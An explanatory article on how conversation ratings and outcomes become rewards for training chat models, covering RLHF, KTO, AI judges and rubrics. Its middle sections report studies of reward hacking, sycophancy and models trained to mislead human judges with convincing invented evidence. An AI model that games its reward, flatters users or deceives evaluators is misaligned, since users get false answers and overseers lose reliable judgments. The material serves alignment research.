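# Conversation outcomes and human preference ratings as rewards for training language models

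## How a conversation is turned into a reward

Companies that build chat models train them partly on judgments about the models' own conversations. Some are *preference ratings*, in which a rater says which of two or more outputs is better. Others are *outcome labels*, which record how a conversation ended or what followed, such as whether a support agent closed the ticket, a programmer kept the suggested code, or a user came back the next day. Someone has to turn both kinds into numbers before training, because the training algorithms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward.

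The usual way to turn a conversation into a reward is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the best-known early method for chat models. It used people's preferences as the reward signal.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF needs a model that can already answer questions. A pretrained language model only continues text, so it may well follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore fine-tune it on written examples of requests and good replies. The InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book. The fine-tuned model is the starting *policy*, the term for the language model in training when it is viewed as a rule for choosing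 replies. The policy gives every possible reply a probability.

Next the developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt from this policy and asks raters which is better. Answers from the current version of the model are called *on-policy data*, though practitioners also use the term for answers from closely related models. They prefer such data because models write differently, so judgments about one model's answers are a less reliable guide to another's.

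People cannot score every answer that training will generate. The third step replaces them with a *reward model*, typically the fine-tuned language model again with a small added layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The developer fits it to the ratings with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

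The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The model then predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100, because σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73. If the rater did choose A, the training loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since it depends only on the difference between the scores and a single score has no meaning on its own.

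In the last step the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for this final stage. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take answers from the trained policy, work out ln(π/π₀) for each, and average. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

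The constant β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Suppose an answer has a score of 2 and the policy now produces it 100 times as often as the starting model did. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the penalty is 0.46 at β = 0.1, which leaves most of the score. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 2.3, which is more than the score.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.5, scoring one point higher than another answer raises an answer's relative probability by a factor of about 7; at β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if the starting model would almost never have written it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives grammatical text as an example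 of what a developer may lose by maximising reward alone. The RLHF Book lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms of training runs that have gone wrong.

### Who judges, what they judge, and the form of the label

A developer who trains a model on human feedback chooses who gives the feedback, what they judge, and how they judge it. In the InstructGPT recipe, a paid rater judges a single answer by comparing it with another. The mathematics doesn't require this combination, so a developer can change one choice without changing the others.

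The judge may be a paid rater who follows written guidelines, though such raters often disagree with one another. The judge may also be a user of the product, who gives *explicit feedback* by pressing a button or *implicit feedback* through what they write or do next. If the judge is a language model or classifier, the result is called a *model-generated label*.

Standard RLHF treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset, so the model's answer does not affect it. In a real conversation, a clumsy question in the second turn can spoil the sixth. Labeling whole conversations captures such effects, but the developer then has to work out which turns were responsible for the outcome, a problem called *credit assignment*.

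Labels also differ in form. A comparison records which of two things is better, a yes-or-no label marks one thing as a pass or a fail, and an ordered scale, such as one to five stars, records how good one thing is. Developers convert between these forms. For its Llama 2 models, Meta added graded ratings to comparisons, so the reward model had to score two answers further apart when their ratings differed more. Developers can also turn star ratings into passes and fails by setting a threshold.

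| Example | Who judges | What they judge | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor picks the better of two answers | Paid rater | One answer | Comparison |
| A language model picks the better of two answers | Model | One answer | Comparison |
| A user presses thumbs-up | User | One answer | Yes or no |
| A classifier marks a support chat "resolved" | Model | Whole conversation | Yes or no |
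| A customer leaves one to five stars after a chat | User | Whole conversation | Ordered scale |

### Training on a label that has no pair

A user who presses thumbs-up has normally seen only one answer, so we don't know how she would have rated another. Likewise, a support chat marked "resolved" happened once, with one customer. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference in reward between two alternatives, r(A) − r(B), so it can't be computed from a single answer or chat.

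A rating of a single answer includes any effect the request itself has on the judge's mood, which would cancel out in a comparison of two answers to the same request. For example, if a customer wants a refund that the company will not grant, a good reply and a bad one may both get a thumbs-down.

One remedy is to train the reward model as an ordinary classifier. The model applies σ to a single score to get p, the probability that the label is good. The loss is −ln p when the label is good and −ln(1 − p) when it is bad. Researchers built such *outcome reward models* for mathematics problems, where a solution is either right or wrong. Policy training then proceeds as before.

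Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method from Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs no reward model. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. KTO also measures probabilities against the starting model, but it doesn't use pairs. Instead, it draws on the prospect theory of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which holds that people perceive outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

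The gain of an answer is s = ln(π/π₀), the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made it. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, which is to say the average of that same quantity over the policy's own answers. In the default setting the loss is

1 − σ(β(s − z)) for an answer with a good label
1 − σ(β(z − s)) for an answer with a bad label

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a well-liked answer 150 times as likely as before, so that s is about 5. If the policy has otherwise changed little and z is 1, the loss falls from its initial 0.50 to 0.40. But if the policy has changed all its answers just as much, z is also 5 and the loss is still 0.50. The loss falls only when training raises the probability of good answers more than that of the rest, which is Ethayarajh and colleagues' intuition for why the method works. To save computation,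 they estimate z by pairing prompts in a training batch with answers to other prompts in the batch, though this estimate is biased.

Real feedback seldom contains equal numbers of good and bad labels, so KTO weights the two separately. When there is one good example for every ten bad ones, the recommended weight on good examples is 10 to 15 times the weight on bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 per cent of the good examples in one dataset, reweighted the rest, and still got a better model than DPO produced from the full set of pairs. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also lists tolerance of imbalanced labels as a strength.

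KTO matched or beat DPO across models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In the test most like a real product, the team kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72 per cent. The KTO model trained on this data won 63.1 per cent of its comparisons with reference answers, compared with 60.0 per cent for DPO trained on the full pairs. The error margins are nearly four points either way, so we can safely conclude only that losing the pairs did no visible harm.

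That is limited evidence about thumbs-up data, because the labels in these experiments came from preference datasets that the team had split into separate answers, not from users who press a button when they feel like it. A "bad" label meant that the answer had lost to the other one. Under this loss, an answer whose s lies very far from the reference point has almost no influence on training. This may limit the damage from users' mistaken clicks, but it can also keep the model from learning from examples that are correct but hard.

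### The reward as a proxy

A reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what is actually wanted. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. Some researchers define the term more strictly, and *RubricArmor* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the true objective falls as the proxy rises. Reward hacking requires no intention, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including answers that scored well by mistake.

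Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimised a policy against the proxies while tracking the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

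In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves followed

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a determines the early gains and b the later damage, and both depend on the proxy and the method. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score in the best-of-n formula peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

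One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single question vary irregularly like this as the number of answers grows, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

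Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, the true score still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. The true score falls only if the proxy fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may have been better in the training data, and a policy that learns this keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

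Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and delayed over-optimisation, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy that had moved a given distance from its starting model had the same gold score with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on the training settings, and the RLHF Book says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives some support for the penalty as a way to control training. Its well-tuned runs with a KL penalty stayed near their starting model, while runs without a reference model were unpredictable. One model size over-optimised severely without a reference model, but two others that had drifted about as far did not immediately collapse.

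The rise and fall also appears in DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods. The formula fit well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, did about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall itself.

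The obvious remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new ratings as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which they collected new labels on the current policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. A model again took the place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased, most of all when they pooled the labels from every round. For most variants the gains tailed off after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, which also implies that each new round adds less than the one before.

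The 2022 study left open how the amount of preference data affects the curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They model training as using noisy comparisons to pick the best of a series of random draws. The smaller of ln M and K sets the limit, so a developer with few labels should let the policy move only a little. More data adds little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √ln M by only 40 per cent. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores. It fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. Their labels came from a 70-billion-parameter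 reward model, and they optimised by selecting or reweighting answers, so it is not yet known whether the formula holds for human labels and for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Many developers have replaced the reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the training reward can still diverge from answer quality under this method. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions against either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three frontier models check the results. Under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. When the policy began earning credit for new medical criteria, the panel unanimously rejected that credit for 39 per cent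 of them early in training and 65 per cent later. Under the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A difference in strictness between judges would not produce this pattern. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole score curve up or down, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when training used the stronger judge, strong models comparing answers without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise. The judge applied the rubrics well enough, but they omitted some of what makes an answer good.

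Gao and colleagues had named this second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, as the main limitation of their own work. Their curves measure only the gap between a reward model and its labels. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to *look* as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved, so even a perfect model of their approval would have taught the same behavior. *Sycophancy*, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can arise in the same way when the people who supply the labels like being agreed with. The RLHF Book suggests that implicit feedback, such as a user closing the tab or asking for another answer, might bring rewards closer to what users want. It adds that the more specific a reward becomes, the greater the risk that training will exploit it.

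## Paid raters comparing two answers

OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, both from 2022, show in detail how paid raters worked in standard RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues described the Anthropic data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The models in both projects were far weaker than current ones.

### Who the raters were and what they were told

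OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a test in which they ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with its own researchers. Of the 19 raters who answered a later survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

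OpenAI showed each rater a prompt, usually one a customer had typed, and four to nine answers to it. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking yields comparisons quickly, since an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI used only one rater for most comparisons.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

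Anthropic recruited workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It chose its regular workers by how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, but didn't check whether their judgments of answers matched anyone else's. Each worker chatted with a model about a task she chose. At every turn she saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply. They also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, and Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

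Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful". In a longer set of instructions, it asked them to check facts and distrust any web link, because the model had no internet access and often made up addresses. The workers still often preferred answers with dead links.

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3 per cent. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63 per cent of roughly 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor. It was low partly because good conversations are hard to judge. When workers reviewed one another's choices, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores.

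### From agreement to accuracy

Two raters who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, so 73 per cent may sound bad. But two people can disagree when only one of them is wrong, which makes agreement lower than accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

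agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, the chance that a rater is right, gives (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. This is about 0.84, or roughly five in six, when raters agree 73 per cent of the time, and about 0.755 when they agree 63 per cent of the time.

The second result needs correcting, because the 63 per cent is the rate at which researchers and crowdworkers agreed, and there is no reason to think the two groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90 per cent of the time, that rate implies that the crowdworkers were right only 66 per cent of the time.

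The calculation also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone gets 46 per cent of them right and guesses on the other 54 per cent. Raters would again agree 73 per cent of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but they would be right only 73 per cent of the time, and asking more people to guess would not improve accuracy.

One way to tell these two situations apart is to take a majority vote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, raters agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time and with the researchers equally often. If the raters' errors were independent, the majority view of three raters should match the researchers about 78 per cent of the time. If every disagreement came from a toss-up, the figure should stay at 72 per cent. The actual figure was 77 per cent, so much of the disagreement in that project looks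 like ordinary mistakes that additional raters can correct.

The researchers on the summary project agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95 per cent, perhaps because discussion uncovers mistakes or because people give way to one another. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, three annotators matched on 94 per cent of paired yes-or-no labels after discussion. The paper presents this figure as a description of their final labels, since they were no longer judging independently.

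More recent measurements suggest that people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and were least consistent where they had first called an answer only "slightly better". The sample is small, with a margin of error of around 11 points, and some of the mismatches may be ties because participants could also answer "about the same". Still, a sizeable part of the disagreement between raters may come from each rater's own inconsistency. Anthropic's decision to discard the weakest preferences looks sensible, given that participants were least consistent on those.

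Agreement is higher when a question has a definite answer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of reasoning paths and judged whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good, or both were bad. All three agreed on 70 of 100 items. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a similar scale, 73 per cent agreement between two options is 0.46.

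At the other extreme, people split on some pairs. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters judged 23 pairs of answers, and agreement on individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. Agreement is 0.40 when six raters split three against three. The range is weak evidence about typical data, because model judges had disagreed on 21 of the pairs.

Errors are not independent when everyone finds the same items hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that in text classification, language models disagreed with people and with one another mostly on the texts that also divided human coders. Ratings can also depend on which people a company hires. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreements between pools of annotators on individual items. In such cases p is hard to interpret, because "right" can only mean "what this group of raters would usually say".

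### Errors that average out and errors that training amplifies

A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error. Suppose such errors leave raters choosing the better answer 84 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula will score that answer higher by ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. Fewer errors would widen the gap, but the order is already correct, and more labels make the estimate more precise.

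The Anthropic data contain a sign of this averaging. The largest reward model was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. OpenAI found that its reward models also generalised beyond the raters they were trained on, correctly predicting 72.4 per cent of those raters' choices and 69.6 per cent of other raters' choices.

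Systematic error pushes most raters in the same direction, so collecting more labels from them doesn't remove it. Suppose that raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and more labels from the same raters will only make that estimate more precise. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by about 58. A real training run stops short of that solution, but it can still turn a mild bias in the labels into a strong bias in the model.

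Some biases come from the instructions. OpenAI asked its raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty, and its researchers suspected this was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

Inconsistent raters can bias results in one direction as well as add random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give opinions they did not hold before being asked, and that cues in the question shape their answers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only added noise around the same average, removing them should have changed the average ratings very little.

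### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked directly for systematic error in human ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of fault in 900 answers, and a separate group rated the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

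They then changed the tone of the answers. Hidden instructions told several models to reply cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if expert in it. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the results, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers marked a sample themselves. With refusals left out, the two groups found errors in these shares of answers:

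| Style of answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked about 300 answers, roughly 60 for each style, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent could be chance. They also acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased. Neither limitation can account for the 22-point gap between the two groups' findings on the assertive answers. Rewarding answers for having no *visible* errors would favor the assertive style.

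It is not certain that training on human ratings makes models more assertive. More assertive answers tended to get higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68), but good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They called this evidence preliminary, and the two models differed in many other ways.

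### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined Anthropic's rating data to see whether raters preferred sycophantic answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

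A second experiment compared corrections with persuasive replies that endorsed a user's false belief. The team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated both kinds of reply for each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from AI judgments, preferred the false reply to a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false reply 45 per cent of the time. Human crowdworkers, five for each pair, generally preferred the explained correction to the false reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

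This was a severe test because the team had picked each false reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring replies, so developers have reason to care how raters respond to the most persuasive falsehoods.

Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: tailoring feedback to the user's opinion of a text and repeating the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, two forms decreased, including repeating mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences cannot be its only cause. The evidence suggests that raters reward agreement slightly and that the reward model did too little to train sycophancy out.

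### Wrong answers after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether people become easier to fool as training proceeds, which neither of those studies did. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks where the truth was known, and had people judge output from before and after training without telling them which was which.

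In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited on Upwork had three minutes each to decide whether the answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the code and write their own tests.

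For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. They had noticed that their students judged programs in much the same way, and the reward matched the students' judgments almost as well as the students matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

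| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, people ended up misjudging 58.5 per cent of outputs, which is worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless.

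The models had become more persuasive. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong choice might contradict itself or invent nonsensical evidence, but after training its invented evidence was convincing and its argument was coherent. The wrong programs had become more tangled, so students gave up reading the code and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

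The programming result is weaker evidence about raters than it appears, because the reward didn't use human ratings. In all three experiments, people also judged one output at a time, under a time limit. Paid raters normally see two answers side by side, and the second answer would sometimes have exposed the mistake in the first.

### Why companies still pay raters

RLHF with raters like these improved models in ways that do not depend on a rater's impression. Anthropic's larger models improved on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose correct answers are fixed in advance. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and raters who had supplied no training data favored it at about the same rate. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on the text supplied, raters found invented information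 in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers and 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

A company can also change what its raters do, which it cannot do with the public. The question it asks them affects how often they agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65 per cent of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. The company can also train raters, pay them to check claims, let them skip subjects they do not know, and send doubtful cases to several people.

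Comparing answers side by side also helps. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators agreed more when they compared two items than when they scored each alone. When scoring items alone, some annotators gave the highest or lowest mark 10 per cent of the time and others 81 per cent. Comparisons remove such differences in how people use a scale, but they would not remove a preference for confident prose if all the raters shared it.

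Giving raters more time should make their labels more accurate, but it does not fully prevent a policy from learning to mislead people. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the correct answers came from three to five people who judged each question with no time limit. The first reward model in their experiment also learned from people who had no time limit, and the policy trained on it still became better at misleading.

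Finally, a paid rater has no personal stake in the answer. The crowdworkers who judged replies to the 266 misconceptions had not made the mistakes themselves, so a correction did not hurt their pride, whereas users rating replies to their own messages may like being agreed with. But a rater with no stake may not know what the user needed. OpenAI's raters had to infer a customer's purpose from the prompt and could not see where the customer would use the answer. Anthropic's raters wrote their own requests, so they knew what they had asked for, but they chose between replies during the chat, before anyone could have tried the advice.

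## A language model as the rater

A company can also give the rater's job to a language model, usually called a *judge*. The judge compares two answers to a request and picks the better one, or scores a single answer. Like most paid raters, it gets no information about how the advice turned out. Researchers call training on the judge's labels *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

The developer writes a standard, which may be one sentence or a long list of criteria, and gives it to the judge model in a prompt with the conversation and the answers to assess. The judge returns a comparison or a score. The developer can then train a reward model on many such labels, as in RLHF, or use the judge's score directly as the reward.

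### Anthropic's principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to replace the crowdworkers who had labelled replies for harmfulness, so they wrote 16 principles for a model to apply instead. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each comparison, they drew a principle at random, showed the model a conversation with two possible replies, labelled A and B, and recorded the probability it gave each letter.

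The team used those probabilities as labels for training the reward model. If the judge gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, the reward model's loss is lowest when it also predicts A with probability 0.7, which means scoring A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A plain "A is better" label would push the two scores apart without limit. When the judge reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme replies. The team therefore limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the gap between the two scores at 0.41.

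Anthropic mixed 182,831 of these AI-labeled harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human-labeled helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The test somewhat favored the AI labels, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones, but had not told this to the workers who supplied the earlier human labels.

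With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. With human labels, this change would have required new instructions and new ratings.

### Google's comparison with human labels

Anthropic had not directly compared the two kinds of label. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so at Google, training policies in the same way on human labels and on labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then judged the results:

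| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

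Their judge's choice matched the human rater's on 78 per cent of summary pairs, slightly above the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people. But the team had kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, which makes the judge's task easier. On helpfulness, the judge matched people on only 69 per cent of pairs, yet the policy trained on its labels did as well as the one trained on human labels. This fits the earlier point that a reward model can average out a good deal of random error.

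Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. They had a smaller judge score each new answer from 1 to 10, and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. In 60 per cent of comparisons, people preferred this version's summaries to those from a policy trained through a reward model with the same judge. One likely reason is that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes.

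### Rubrics and current practice

A question such as "which reply is less harmful?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. A rubric spells out more of the standard. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 gives a value s between 0 and 1, and the rubric reward is the weighted average

reward = Σ(w × s) / Σw

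where w is the weight of each criterion. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives weight 3 to the correct dose, 2 to a warning about alcohol and 1 to clear wording. An answer with the right dose, half a warning and clear wording earns (3 + 1 + 1)/6, or 0.83. An answer with the wrong dose that is otherwise perfect still earns 0.5.

For this reason, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that rubrics weight factual correctness above style and include negative criteria for frequent or dangerous mistakes. It also advises basing rubrics on expert knowledge and writing each item so that a judge can check it on its own. Another model or the policy itself may write the rubric. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a policy that writes its own rubric could earn a high reward by setting trivial criteria, so the paper's method also scores the policy's answers against an external rubric.

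*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 used rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, but have documented this only in part. The criteria for GLM-5's chat data include consistency over long dialogues.

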